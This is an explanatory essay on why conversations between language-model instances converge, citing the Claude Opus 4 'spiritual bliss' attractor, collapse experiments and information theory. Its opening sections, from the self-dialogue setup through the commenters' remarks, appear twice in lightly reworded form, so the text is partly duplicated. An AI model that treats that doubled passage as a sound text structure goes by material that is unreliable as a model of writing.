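# Does a Lack of Outside Input Make Self-Talking Language Models Converge?

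## The closed conversation and the missing-input explanation

A large language model is a program that continues text. It reads everything written so far, computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment), picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers train such models further to act as assistants, so that the continuation reads as a helpful reply to what a person has typed. In an ordinary conversation, the person supplies much of what is new, such as a question, a correction, a file or a change of subject.

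Researchers and hobbyists also connect two models so that each replies to the other, without a person taking part, and let the exchange run for dozens or hundreds of messages. These conversations often settle on a few themes, repeat set phrases, or dwindle to single symbols and blank messages. One explanation is that the models receive nothing new, so they can only rework what is already in the transcript. People who offer this explanation mean several different things by it, and what would count as evidence depends on which one they mean.

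### How a self-dialogue works

A self-dialogue is a conversation between two or more instances (separately running copies) of one model. An instance carries only the transcript from one message to the next, and rereads it each time. For two instances, A and B, the script that runs the experiment keeps two versions of the transcript. The first labels A's messages "assistant" and B's "user", and the second swaps the labels. The script sends the first version to A, adds A's reply to both versions, then does the same with the second version and B, and so on. Each instance therefore receives the other's words in the slot that held a person's words during training.

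This has odd effects. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, a write-up of one weekend's runs with Anthropic's Claude models, describes pairs that argued over which was the real Claude and others that began greeting the person running the script.

Four settings matter. A turn is usually one message, but *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) counts two successive replies as one turn, so its 25-turn conversations hold 50 messages. The context window is the most text a model can read at once, and when a transcript outgrows it, the script has to drop or compress part of it. The system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Sampling is the random draw that picks each token, and temperature controls how often unlikely tokens are picked.

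The experimenter then supplies an opening prompt. In one typical set-up, aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan (2026), in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", five openings like "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", and 30 turns. The models received no outside input after the opening.

In symbols, let *s* be the system prompt, *m*₀ the opening prompt and *m*₁, *m*₂, … the messages. Each new message is a random draw from the model's distribution *p*:

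*m*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*( · | *s*, *m*₀, *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ )

Everything to the right of the bar either existed before the start or came from *p* earlier, so the loop is closed. It stays closed in a mixed dialogue, where two different models take turns supplying *p*. External input is text that enters after the start and that the models did not generate from the transcript, such as a news item, a tool result or a person's message. It is transient if it appears once and then leaves the context, and sustained if it keeps arriving or stays there. Sampling adds a little chance with every draw, so two runs from the same opening will differ. This randomness can change the course of a conversation, but it does not count as external input here because it carries no information about the world.

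### What happened with Claude Opus 4

The question became prominent in May 2025, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing how the company tested the model. Researchers had connected two instances of the model and given them openings such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence.

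The conversations then followed a fairly fixed order. They moved from philosophical discussion to profuse mutual thanks, and then to spiritual and poetic language that was often Buddhist in tone but made almost no mention of supernatural beings. By turn 30, most had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and they commonly included Sanskrit, exchanges of emoji, or "silence" in the form of empty space.

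The card backs this up with word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average, and "eternal" in 99.5% of them, about 54 times on average. Emoji use was much less uniform. The most widespread emoji appeared in 65.5% of transcripts, while a spiral appeared in only 16.5%, but 2,725 times in one of them. Anthropic called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training.

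Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, the Anthropic researchers who ran these experiments, discussed them in an interview, *Claude Finds God* (2025). Fish had tried to lead the models as little as possible and had expected that they would need a lot of steering to reach such a state. Bowman described it as the default outcome unless a prompt pushed the models elsewhere. The instances would discuss a subject, come to a natural stopping point, start expressing gratitude for the discussion, and then move into bliss. By his description, the spiral begins when the subject runs out, which is roughly when the missing-input explanation would predict.

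The experiment cannot settle whether a lack of outside input causes the convergence, because it had no arm in which outside text kept arriving. Two side results bear on the question, though. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, and these conversations included the philosophy and gratitude but not the mysticism or silence. The instances had no more input than before, so a few turns without outside text were not enough to produce the mysticism or silence, but we don't know where the conversations would have gone by turn 30. The state also appeared within 50 turns in roughly 13% of automated evaluations that gave the model a task or role.

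"Attractor" is a term from the study of dynamical systems. In conversations, it means a theme, style or repeating pattern that they reach from different starts and tend to return to after a disturbance. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses a more cautious phrase, "attractor-like basins", for bounded end regions that recur whenever a given model converses with itself. The Opus 4 conversations clearly reached such a pattern from different starts, but nobody disturbed the open-ended runs to test whether they would return to it.

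Convergence, the broader term, covers both a fall in the variety of a conversation's content as it goes on and the arrival of separate conversations at similar endings. The first can happen without the second if, for example, ten conversations each shrink to a different phrase. To measure variety, researchers usually turn each stretch of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute how far apart the embeddings are. A common distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is zero when they point in the same direction. Semantic diversity measured this way can fall while the vocabulary is still growing, as it does when two models find ever more ornate words for the same idea.

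### Three strengths of the claim

A forum post, *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to “not get too comfortable” come from?*, argues that two models with no particular instructions and "nothing to introduce variety" will quickly fall into a loop, elaborating on the same thing in increasingly grandiose language. In its example, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, started with the nature of consciousness and escalated to consciousness "giggling at itself". The example shows the conversation narrowing but doesn't establish how much the lack of variety contributed, and there are at least three answers to that question.

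The most ambitious version of this explanation is that closure alone makes any model that keeps conditioning on its own output cover less and less ground. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) come closest to this claim in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They ran groups of model instances with no topic and no outside contact, and found that the range of meaning narrowed. They suggest that such collapse may "arise more broadly in closed generative systems" and not only from flaws in training, partly because the narrowing persisted when they suppressed one model's tendency to agree, and also in model variants that hobbyists had retrained to refuse less. A similar levelling-off appeared when a single model read only its own output. They propose a feedback mechanism in which phrases that already dominate the transcript become more likely in the next message, which makes them more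 dominant still.

Kong and colleagues rightly treat the theorems they cite as analogies, and say that these do not make collapse unavoidable. A more serious limit on the missing-input explanation is that their experiments do not show that a lack of input causes collapse. Nearly all their runs were closed, and the only outside material they added was a random disturbance every 30 rounds. Their comparison with human discussions on Reddit changes the speakers as well as the openness of the conversation. They call for experiments with human input and external data.

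Commenters under the post by aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan compared the models with people. One asked what people would do in sensory deprivation tanks with only a radio link to each other. Another imagined two uninteresting people in adjacent cells for a month, who tell their favourite stories, perhaps try to convert each other, and eventually fall into attractors of their own. A third thought people differ from the models because of the "thousand interrupts" of ordinary life. A fourth pointed to hunger, thirst and sleep, which would force even people with nothing else to talk about to change the subject. I find the fourth comment the most useful because it identifies a source of input that even a prisoner has but a transcript lacks.

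## The closed conversation and the missing-input explanation

A large language model is a program that continues text. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or word fragment) given the text so far, picks one, appends it and repeats. Developers train these models further to act as assistants, so that the continuation reads as a helpful reply to the person's last message. In an ordinary conversation, the person supplies much of what is new, such as a question, a correction, a file or a change of subject.

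Researchers and hobbyists have also connected two models so that each replies to the other, with no person involved, and let the exchange run for dozens or hundreds of messages. These conversations often settle on a few themes, repeat set phrases, or shrink to single symbols and blank messages. One explanation is that nothing new comes in, so the models can only rework what is already in the transcript. People who offer this explanation mean several different things by it, and what would count as evidence depends on which they mean.

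### How a self-dialogue works

A self-dialogue is a conversation between two or more instances (separately running copies) of one model. An instance carries nothing from one message to the next except the transcript, which it rereads each time. The script that runs the experiment therefore keeps two versions of the transcript. The first labels copy A's messages "assistant" and copy B's "user", and the second swaps the labels. The script sends the first version to A, adds A's reply to both versions, sends the second version to B, and so on. Each copy thus receives the other's messages under the label normally used for a person's.

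This has odd effects. *Attractor States in Model-to-Model Conversation*, which reports on one weekend's runs with Anthropic's Claude models, describes some pairs that argued over which of them was the real Claude and others that began greeting the person running the script.

Four settings matter. A turn is usually one message, but *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) counts two successive replies as one turn, so its 25-turn conversations hold 50 messages. The context window is the most text a model can process at once, and when a transcript outgrows it, the script has to drop or compress part of it. The system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Sampling is the random draw by which the program picks each token, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks unlikely ones.

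An opening prompt then starts the conversation. In one typical set-up, aryaj, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan (2026), in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, used the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", five openings like "Feel free to pursue whatever you want", and 30 turns. The models had no contact with the world after the opening.

In symbols, let *s* be the system prompt, *m*₀ the opening prompt and *m*₁, *m*₂, … the messages. Each new message is a random draw from the model's distribution *p*:

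*m*ₜ₊₁ ~ *p*( · | *s*, *m*₀, *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ )

Everything to the right of the bar either existed before the start or was generated by *p* earlier, so the conversation is a closed loop, even in a mixed dialogue where two different models take turns supplying *p*. External input is text that enters after the start and that the models did not generate from the transcript, such as a news item, a tool result or a person's message. It is transient if it appears once and then leaves the context, and sustained if it keeps arriving or stays there. Sampling adds a little randomness at every draw, so two runs from the same opening will differ. This randomness can change the course of a conversation, but it does not count as external input here because it carries no information about the world.

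### What happened with Claude Opus 4

The question became prominent in May 2025, when Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document describing how the company tested the model. Anthropic's researchers had two instances of the model talk to each other, giving them openings such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of the conversations, the instances quickly turned to consciousness, self-awareness or the nature of their own existence.

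The conversations then moved in a fairly fixed order from philosophical discussion to profuse mutual thanks, and from there to spiritual and poetic language that often drew on Buddhist themes but almost never mentioned supernatural beings. By turn 30, most had reached themes of cosmic unity or collective consciousness, and they commonly included Sanskrit, exchanges of emoji, or "silence" in the form of empty space.

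The card supports this with word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns each. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, an average of about 96 times, and "eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them, an average of about 54 times. Emoji use varied much more. The most widespread emoji appeared in 65.5% of transcripts, while a spiral appeared in only 16.5%, but 2,725 times in one of them. Anthropic called the pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it emerged without intentional training for it.

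Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, the Anthropic researchers who ran these experiments, described them further in an interview, *Claude Finds God* (2025). Fish had tried to lead the models as little as possible and had expected that reaching such a state would take a lot of steering. Bowman described it as the default outcome unless a prompt pushed the models elsewhere. He said the instances would discuss a subject, reach a natural stopping point, start thanking each other for the discussion, and go on from there into bliss. By his account, the spiral begins when the subject runs out, which is roughly when it should begin if the missing-input explanation is right.

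The experiment cannot show whether a lack of outside input causes the convergence, because it had no condition in which outside text kept arriving, but two other results are relevant. When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, having reached the philosophy and gratitude but not the mysticism or silence. They had no more outside input than before, so a few turns without it were not enough to produce the mysticism or silence, though it is unknown where those conversations would have gone by turn 30. The state also appeared within 50 turns in roughly 13% of automated evaluations that gave the model a task or role.

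"Attractor" is a term from dynamical systems that, applied to conversations, means a theme, style or repeating pattern that they reach from different starts and tend to return to after a disturbance. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses a more cautious phrase, "attractor-like basins", for bounded end regions that recur whenever a given model converses with itself. The Opus 4 conversations largely did reach such a pattern from different starts, but nobody disturbed the open-ended runs, so they did not test whether the conversations would return to it.

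Convergence is the broader term, covering both a fall in the variety of a conversation's content as it goes on and the arrival of separate conversations at similar endings. One can happen without the other. For example, ten conversations could each shrink to a single phrase, and all ten phrases could differ. To measure variety, researchers usually turn each stretch of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute how far apart the embeddings are. A common distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is zero when they point the same way. Semantic diversity measured this way can fall while the vocabulary is still growing, as it does when two models keep finding more ornate words for the same idea.

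### Three strengths of the claim

The forum post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* says that two models with no particular instructions and "nothing to introduce variety" will quickly fall into a loop, elaborating on the same thing, often in increasingly grandiose language. Its example is a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that began with the nature of consciousness and escalated to consciousness "giggling at itself". The example shows the conversation narrowing, but not how much the lack of variety contributed.

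The broadest claim is that closure alone produces convergence, so any model that keeps conditioning on its own output will produce less and less varied text. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) come closest to this claim in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*. They ran groups of model instances with no topic and no outside input, and found that the range of meaning narrowed. They suggest that such collapse may "arise more broadly in closed generative systems" and not only from flaws in training, partly because the narrowing persisted when they suppressed one model's tendency to agree and when they used variants that hobbyists had retrained to refuse less. They propose a feedback mechanism in which phrases that already dominate the transcript become more likely in the next message, which makes them still more dominant.

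Kong and colleagues rightly treat the theorems they cite as analogies, and write that these do not make collapse unavoidable. A more serious limit on the missing-input explanation is that they never supplied a steady stream of outside input. The only outside material in their experiments was a random disturbance every 30 rounds, and their comparison with human discussions on Reddit changes the speakers as well as the openness of the conversation. Nearly all their runs were closed, but this does not show that closure caused the collapse. They call for experiments with human input and external data.

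Commenters under the post by aryaj, Nanda and Rajamanoharan compared the models with people. One asked what people would do in sensory deprivation tanks with only a radio link to each other. Another imagined two uninteresting people in adjacent cells for a month, who tell their favourite stories, perhaps try to convert each other, and eventually fall into attractors of their own. A third thought the difference was the "thousand interrupts" of ordinary life, and a fourth pointed to hunger, thirst and sleep, which force a change of subject. The remark about hunger is the most useful, because it identifies input that prisoners still get and models talking to each other do not. But isolation does not explain why one pair of models ended in Sanskrit and another, GPT-5.2 in the same post, ended in designs for engineering systems.

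A second position is that a closed conversation lets biases already in the model take over, rather than pushing it in a direction of its own. Scott Alexander argued for this in June 2025 in *The Claude Bliss Attractor*. He starts with an experiment in which users had ChatGPT reproduce a picture, fed the result back in, and repeated this hundreds of times. Each copy had small errors in the same direction, and eventually every figure had become the same racial caricature and the rest of the picture had vanished. He suggests that training Claude to be friendly and curious made it "kind of a hippie", with a bias toward spiritual talk. This bias would be too small to show in an answer about flatworm genetics but would accumulate in a conversation with no grounding.

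A simple example shows how grounding in outside text would limit the drift. If each reply moves the tone one unit toward the spiritual, the tone is 30 units from its starting point after 30 replies. If outside text also moves the tone a tenth of the way back with each reply, the drift levels off at about ten units, where the two movements cancel out. A single interruption resets the tone only once, and the drift then starts again.

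Bowman thought Alexander's account was about right. Fish was surprised that one of the many biases Claude must have won so consistently. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, raised a better objection. If each copy exaggerates the other, the conversation should grow more manic, but it winds down to silence. *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state*, a forum post, offers a possible reply. It suggests that each turn may increase simplicity, perhaps because the two positions have converged and leave less to say, and the process would then end in silence. This repairs the account, but only by letting the amplified quantity be almost anything. Comparing different models in the same closed setup gives the account firmer support. When Anthropic repeated the experiment for its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its newer models no longer reached the bliss ending and fell into other repetitive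 endings instead.

The weakest version holds that closure affects only how fast a conversation converges, and that an open one would eventually converge too. Hardly anyone defends this. The closest is a commenter under the same post on attractor states, who fed a very small model's output back into it for 100,000 tokens at a time and concluded that with no human in the loop descent is inevitable and "the only question is the timescale". Since the commenter still counts on a human to prevent the collapse, this is really the closure-alone claim with a added point about timing. The runs don't clearly support it. At one temperature, the model collapsed by step 15,000 with a memory of 256 tokens, but with a memory of 64 tokens it wandered, with frequent escapes, for the whole run. A finite run can't show whether the model was collapsing slowly or would never collapse.

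### What each version predicts

| Claim | Outside text arrives once, then leaves | Outside text keeps arriving | Outside text stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure alone produces convergence | Variety rises, then falls again | Variety holds up | Every model narrows |
| Closure lets existing biases take over | A detour, then a return to the model's usual theme | Drift levels off, unless the input leans the same way as the bias | Each model heads for its own theme |
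| Closure affects only speed | The same ending, some turns later | The same ending, much later | The same ending, sooner |

Adding text once is the easiest experiment to run but the least informative, because under all three claims the conversation would converge again afterwards. Sustained input can distinguish the speed claim from the other two, provided the runs are long enough to show whether the input prevents convergence or only delays it. To separate the closure-alone claim from the bias claim, an experimenter has to swap the model and see whether the conversation ends differently.

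The table's first row also contains a second claim, that closure is necessary for convergence. A closed loop that stays varied would refute the claim that closure is sufficient, but that claim implies nothing about open conversations. The prediction that a conversation stays varied while outside text keeps arriving requires closure to be necessary as well. A conversation that narrows despite a steady supply of new information would count against only the claim that closure is necessary.

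Several other causes could produce the same narrowing, regardless of how much outside input the models receive: training that rewards agreement, the lack of any way to end the conversation, character training that makes a model warmer, and training text that already describes how AI systems behave.

"Input" can mean new material or a purpose. The post on three explanations of the bliss state raises the possibility that a self-dialogue is missing a user to help, and Anthropic's 2026 card refers to "a lack of directedness in the absence of an external objective". Experiments can test these separately by giving two models either a task at the start with no further material, or a feed of headlines with no purpose.

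## What theory predicts for a loop without input

The predictions in the table come from informal reasoning about drift, but part of that reasoning can be made exact. The state of the conversation at turn *t*, written *S*ₜ, is the whole transcript so far. In a closed loop, the next state depends only on the model, *S*ₜ and the random draws that pick the tokens. This makes the conversation a Markov chain, and mathematicians have theorems about where such chains end up.

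In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) applied these theorems to a single model that keeps extending its own text. The context window can contain only finitely many possible texts. Each new token changes the current text into another of these, and once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. They proved that the long-run frequencies of these texts settle into the same stationary distribution whatever the prompt was.

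The stationary distribution gives how often each text turns up, and it can cover a great many texts, so this result does not prove that closed conversations converge. Zekri and colleagues expect the distribution to be heavy-tailed for a good model, which means that rare texts keep appearing. Most experiments also end too early for the result to be informative. The theorem's bound on the remaining distance to the stationary distribution is empty until the model has generated about two full context windows of text, and a 30-turn self-dialogue usually fits inside one.

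The same holds for a tiny model they trained on a string of 0s and 1s. They computed that its chain needed about 30 steps to settle at temperature 2 and 300 at temperature 1, and that at 0.2 it had not settled after a million. A higher temperature made the starting text stop affecting the output sooner, even though it also makes the output more varied. Only temperature zero, at which the program always picks the most likely token, guarantees repetition. The same window then always leads to the same next token, and because there are finitely many windows, one of them must eventually recur, after which the text cycles forever. This can take a very long time. By their count, the table of possible transitions for GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, has about 10⁹⁶³² nonzero entries.

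### Losing the start is not narrowing

The data processing inequality is another theorem that people bring to this question. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) gives the loose version, that post-processing cannot increase information. For a closed loop, it reads

*I*(*S*₀; *S*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*S*₀; *S*ₜ)

where *I*, the mutual information, is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another.

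A fair coin toss holds one bit of information. If the result is sent down a line that flips it 10% of the time, the bit that comes out carries 1 − *H*(0.1) ≈ 0.53 bits about the toss, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) is the uncertainty of an event with probability *p*. A second such line raises the chance of a wrong value to 18%, which leaves 0.32 bits. After five lines the chance is about 34% and 0.08 bits remain, and no later line can restore the lost information.

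The output stays as varied as it was at the start, even as it loses its connection with the toss. After five lines, or five hundred, the bit is still 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so its entropy (its uncertainty, in bits) is still one bit. Other channels behave differently. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* notes that the entropy of a channel's output can be higher than, lower than or equal to that of its input.

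Psychologists use this difference in a method called iterated learning. One participant estimates a quantity from some data, the experimenter generates new data from that estimate, and the next estimate is based on those data. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) explains that if everyone shares the same prior beliefs and answers by drawing at random from what they believe, the chain ends up sampling from the whole prior. Under those assumptions, a model with a prior of 70% for philosophy and 30% for engineering would keep returning to both topics in those proportions. The opening would no longer matter and the model's biases would show, but the chain would not settle on one theme.

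The inequality constrains an ordinary self-dialogue even less, because the transcript keeps the first message. While that message is still in the context window, *S*ₜ contains all the information about it, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The inequality also doesn't apply from one message to the next, since each instance rereads the whole transcript. Message 40 can quote the first message word for word even if message 39 was a single emoji.

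*The Reasoning Trap* (Shin, 2026) applies the theorem to debates between copies of one model, assuming that each round depends only on the round before. If the debaters see the evidence only once, their connection to it can then only weaken, but showing it again in every round can rebuild that connection. In tests on 300 scientific claims, one debate format kept 88% of the accuracy that the model had without debate, but a score for how well the evidence supported its reasoning fell by 43%. A procedure that kept returning to the evidence retained 98% of that score. These results support the distinction between transient and sustained input, but they concern support from evidence rather than convergence, and debaters can lose touch with their source while still producing a wide range of arguments.

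The lack of new information also doesn't stop a loop from producing new statements. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that computation can bring out consequences that are only implicit in fixed data. Two models that start from a set of axioms could go on deriving theorems that neither had written before, and a loop could even count upward forever without repeating a number. But a loop could not learn facts that its starting data don't determine, such as today's weather.

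Kong and colleagues cite, as one analogy, a bound of about log *t* on how much the shortest description of the output can grow by round *t*. The counting loop satisfies this bound but never repeats itself. A loop that samples its tokens need not satisfy it, because random draws can make text harder to describe.

### A pull toward favoured states

For variety to fall, the loop needs a tendency to move toward some states rather than others. The simplest model of such a tendency follows a single number *x*, such as how spiritual the conversation is:

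*x*(*t*+1) = *m* + *a*(*x*(*t*) − *m*) + *u*(*t*)

Here *m* is the level toward which the conversation tends, *a* is the share of the distance from *m* that remains after each turn, and *u*(*t*) is whatever pushes the conversation at turn *t*. Closing the loop sets the outside part of *u* to zero. The pull toward *m* comes from *a*, not from closing the loop, and closing the loop does not determine *m*. If *m* differs between models, a closed loop brings out biases that the models already had, as Scott Alexander argued.

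Suppose *a* is 0.8 and a news item moves the conversation by one unit. After ten turns, 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of that displacement remains, and after 30 turns about 0.1%. If a push of size *u* arrives at every turn instead, the displacement builds toward *u*/(1 − *a*), or 5*u*, where each push replaces what the pull removes. When the pushes stop, the displacement shrinks at the same rate as after a single push.

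The equation also shows that rare interruptions have little effect. A unit push every 30 turns displaces the conversation by a sixth of a unit on average, compared with five units if the push comes every turn. Each push has almost completely faded by the time the next one arrives. The random disturbances that Kong and colleagues added every 30 rounds therefore test the effect of repeated transient input.

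But a conversation can stay away from *m* without being varied. A constant push changes where it settles, but it may be just as narrow there. For example, a person who repeats the same reminder at every turn might keep two models on tax law and out of mysticism, while the models find less and less to add. To keep the conversation varied, the pushes have to differ from one another. If they have typical size *u* and change direction at random from turn to turn, the conversation typically wanders about 1.7*u* from *m*. If many in a row point the same way, as they would when someone pursues one topic before moving to the next, it can travel nearly 5*u* in each direction. The mathematical model therefore predicts that pursuing a series of topics for many turns each will keep a conversation more varied than adding the same amount of unrelated text.

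Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, fitted a version of this equation to real text. They passed 20 human-written texts down chains of 50 model instances, each of which saw only the previous text and a fixed instruction. They then fitted a straight line, with slope *s* and intercept *I*, to predict a property of the final text, such as its length or toxicity, from the same property of the first text. The attractor is at *I*/(1 − *s*) and has strength 1 − *s*. Because the line spans 50 steps, *s* corresponds to *a*⁵⁰ in the equation above.

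Every combination of model, instruction and property in the study had an attractor, though the criterion is lenient, since any slope between −1 and 1 counts. The comparison between instructions is more informative. The pull was strongest when the models were told to continue the text, weaker when they were told to take inspiration from it, and weakest when they were told to rephrase it. No new material entered under any of these instructions, so the lack of input can't explain the difference, which probably comes from how much freedom each instruction left the model.

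The evidence for a gradual return in conversations with a goal is weaker. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) measured how far a model's next-token probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, their stand-in for behaviour that keeps to the goal. This distance fluctuated around a stable level. In simulated customer-service conversations, reminders of the goal at turns four and seven lowered the average distance by 6 to 12%. In some cases the drift then resumed, as the equation predicts after a temporary push.

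They also regressed the change in distance at each turn on the current distance, and took the negative slopes as evidence of a restoring force. But most of the slopes were close to −1, which puts *a* close to zero. When *a* is zero, the distance scatters independently around a fixed level, with no gradual return, and that scatter alone produces a slope near −1. For one model with reminders the slope was −2.4, which implies an *a* of −1.4, and at that value the swings would grow without limit. The reminders had an effect, but we can't judge from these fits how strongly a conversation returns to its old course.

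### Turing's question

Alan Turing raised the same issue in 1950. As Kong and colleagues recount, he compared a machine that receives an idea to a piano string that sounds when a hammer strikes it and then falls quiet. He asked whether a machine could instead resemble a nuclear pile above its critical size, in which one incoming neutron starts a growing chain reaction.

If each idea prompts *r* further ideas on average, a single injected idea leads to an average of *r*ⁿ ideas in the *n*th round. With *r* = 0.8, the chain produces about five ideas in total before it dies out. With *r* = 1.1, the thirtieth round alone produces about 17. A subcritical conversation, with *r* below 1, therefore needs continued outside input to stay productive, while a supercritical one, with *r* above 1, could keep going after a good opening.

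Kong and colleagues conclude that their systems resemble the subcritical kind, because the disturbances had no lasting effect. That describes their results reasonably well, but the disturbances were passages unrelated to the conversation, and *r* presumably depends on the idea as well as the system. A paragraph about ducks may die away in a system where a new proof technique would lead to more and more new ideas.

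Growth would not guarantee variety either. A real conversation has many dimensions, and *a* could be above 1 in one and below 1 in all the others. The conversation would then escalate on one theme while the other themes faded, which is roughly what happened when Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 discussed consciousness.

### How repetition could reinforce itself

The restoring-force equation leaves out the random pushes that sampling adds. As long as these pushes stay the same size, conversations will reach the same region but keep moving around within it. A conversation can narrow to a set phrase only if the randomness also decreases.

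Induction heads could explain both the pull and the shrinking. Attention heads let a model draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed them. If "dance" has usually followed "eternal" in a transcript, the head makes "dance" more likely the next time "eternal" appears. Each repetition adds another example to copy, which could drive the feedback that Kong and colleagues propose and would also make the next message easier to predict.

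They looked for this process in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They identified its induction heads using repeated sequences of random tokens, then ran finished transcripts through the model. In 759 cases where a token had several successors, they compared the dominant successor with the alternatives. The model's raw score (logit) for the dominant one was 3.92 higher on average, or odds of about 50 to 1, and it was the top prediction in 61% of cases. The model favoured the dominant successor more in rounds where the heads attended to it more, with a correlation of 0.62.

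This is good evidence that the mechanism operates on such transcripts, but not that it causes the narrowing. They did not switch the heads off to see whether conversations would stay varied. They also give no comparison with human text, where a competent model should also predict that common phrases will recur. Even if induction heads do cause the narrowing, what they repeat will depend on what enters the transcript, because they copy a phrase from a news item as readily as a mantra.

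They also report that rare words disappear. They identified the tokens that made up the most common tenth and the rarest tenth of the text in the first 40 rounds, then checked which were still in use in the last ten of the 200 rounds. Of the common tokens, 92% were still in use, compared with only 17% of the rare ones. Much of this gap would appear even in a conversation that was not narrowing, because a token that turns up on average once in 40 rounds has about a 22% chance of appearing in any particular ten. Without a comparison text that keeps its variety, the 17% is weak evidence that rare words are disappearing.

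Their compression test is more convincing because it has controls. They measured how much the earlier transcript helped a file compressor shorten each new stretch of text. A run's own history helped more than the history of another run by the same model, and more than its own history in shuffled order, and both advantages grew as the run went on. Later messages therefore reuse more of their own conversation, not just the model's habitual style, as the feedback account predicts.

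Kong and colleagues compare this feedback with model collapse, the loss of variety that can follow when developers train models on text from earlier models. The case that outside data matters is clearer there. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) proves that when successive training rounds change the model less and less, the gain from each round shrinks, and argues that external data can raise it again. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) also counts feedback from an environment, or from a fixed checker independent of the model, as an outside signal. An experiment by Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, supports this wider view. They trained two models on model-written text for ten generations and measured how systematically the form of sentences followed their meaning. The measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation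 and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Discarding a random 30% of the text did not prevent the decline, but discarding the 30% that a separate model scored lowest on tasks such as question answering did. Selecting outputs for a purpose may therefore help a closed loop even without new material. The parallel with conversation is loose, though, because training changes the model's weights, while in a self-dialogue the weights stay fixed and the opening stays in the transcript.

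### Is silence an entropy minimum?

The silent endings have prompted a more ambitious argument, that any closed conversation should end in silence. Training rewards a model for predicting the next token well. On this view, when two models talk, each message makes the next one more predictable, so the entropy of the conversation should fall steadily to a minimum, where nothing remains to be said. Spiritual talk would then be only the way Claude's conversations reach silence.

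Training reduces a model's surprise at text that already exists, and that surprise is lowest when the model is exactly as uncertain as the text warrants. For a fair coin, a model that gives each side 50% has an average surprise of one bit. A model that gives heads 90% has an average surprise of 1.74 bits, so training would push it back toward 50%. Later training as an assistant may well make a model more confident than the text warrants, but that would result from the particular training, not from learning to predict.

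Theory partly supports the claim that conversations become more predictable. In a process whose statistics stay the same over time, a longer history never makes the next symbol harder to predict on average. But the uncertainty levels off at a value called the entropy rate, which can be well above zero. A novel, for example, becomes easier to predict as the reader learns its names and style, but the reader still can't predict every word.

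Endless repetition of one word has almost no entropy, and neither does counting, so low entropy does not single out silence either. The Claude Opus 4 transcript that filled with spirals was highly predictable in places without being silent. In Perez and colleagues' chains, texts became shorter on average with GPT-3.5 and Llama3-8B but longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral-8x7B, which is hard to reconcile with a shared tendency toward silence.

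An experimenter could test the claim about predictability by recording token probabilities throughout a self-dialogue. A steady fall would support the feedback account but would not explain the blank messages. The models may send those simply because they have finished saying goodbye and the script keeps prompting them for another message.

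## What happens when nothing is added

If a lack of outside input is enough to make conversations converge, the effect should be easiest to see in conversations with no topic, no task and no new text. Kong and colleagues ran fifteen of these for 1,000 rounds each. In each conversation, three instances of one model received names and a prompt that placed them in "an infinite space with no constraints or rules", where they could take any action they wanted. They spoke in random order each round, and when one addressed the others, the others replied. A referee model decided who received each message but contributed nothing to the conversation. Each instance saw the latest rounds, plus older messages retrieved from the conversation's own history. The five models were GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-4-mini, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek-V3 and Microsoft's Phi-4, with three runs each.

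### Distance, breadth and vocabulary

Kong and colleagues tracked each conversation by cutting it into stretches of ten rounds, computing an embedding for each stretch, and measuring its cosine distance from the first. They call this "within-run semantic diversity", but it measures how far a conversation has moved from its start rather than how varied it is. A pair of models that moved from philosophy to blank messages and stayed there would score high, while a group that covered twenty subjects and then returned to its opening would end with a low score.

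Two of their other measures capture variety more directly. The Vendi score estimates the effective number of different meanings in a set of passages, divided by the number of passages. For ten passages, it is 1 when all are unrelated and 0.1 when all mean the same thing. The researchers also fitted a topic model, an algorithm that infers topics from words that tend to occur together, and computed the effective number of topics in each stretch. A stretch split evenly between two topics scores 2.

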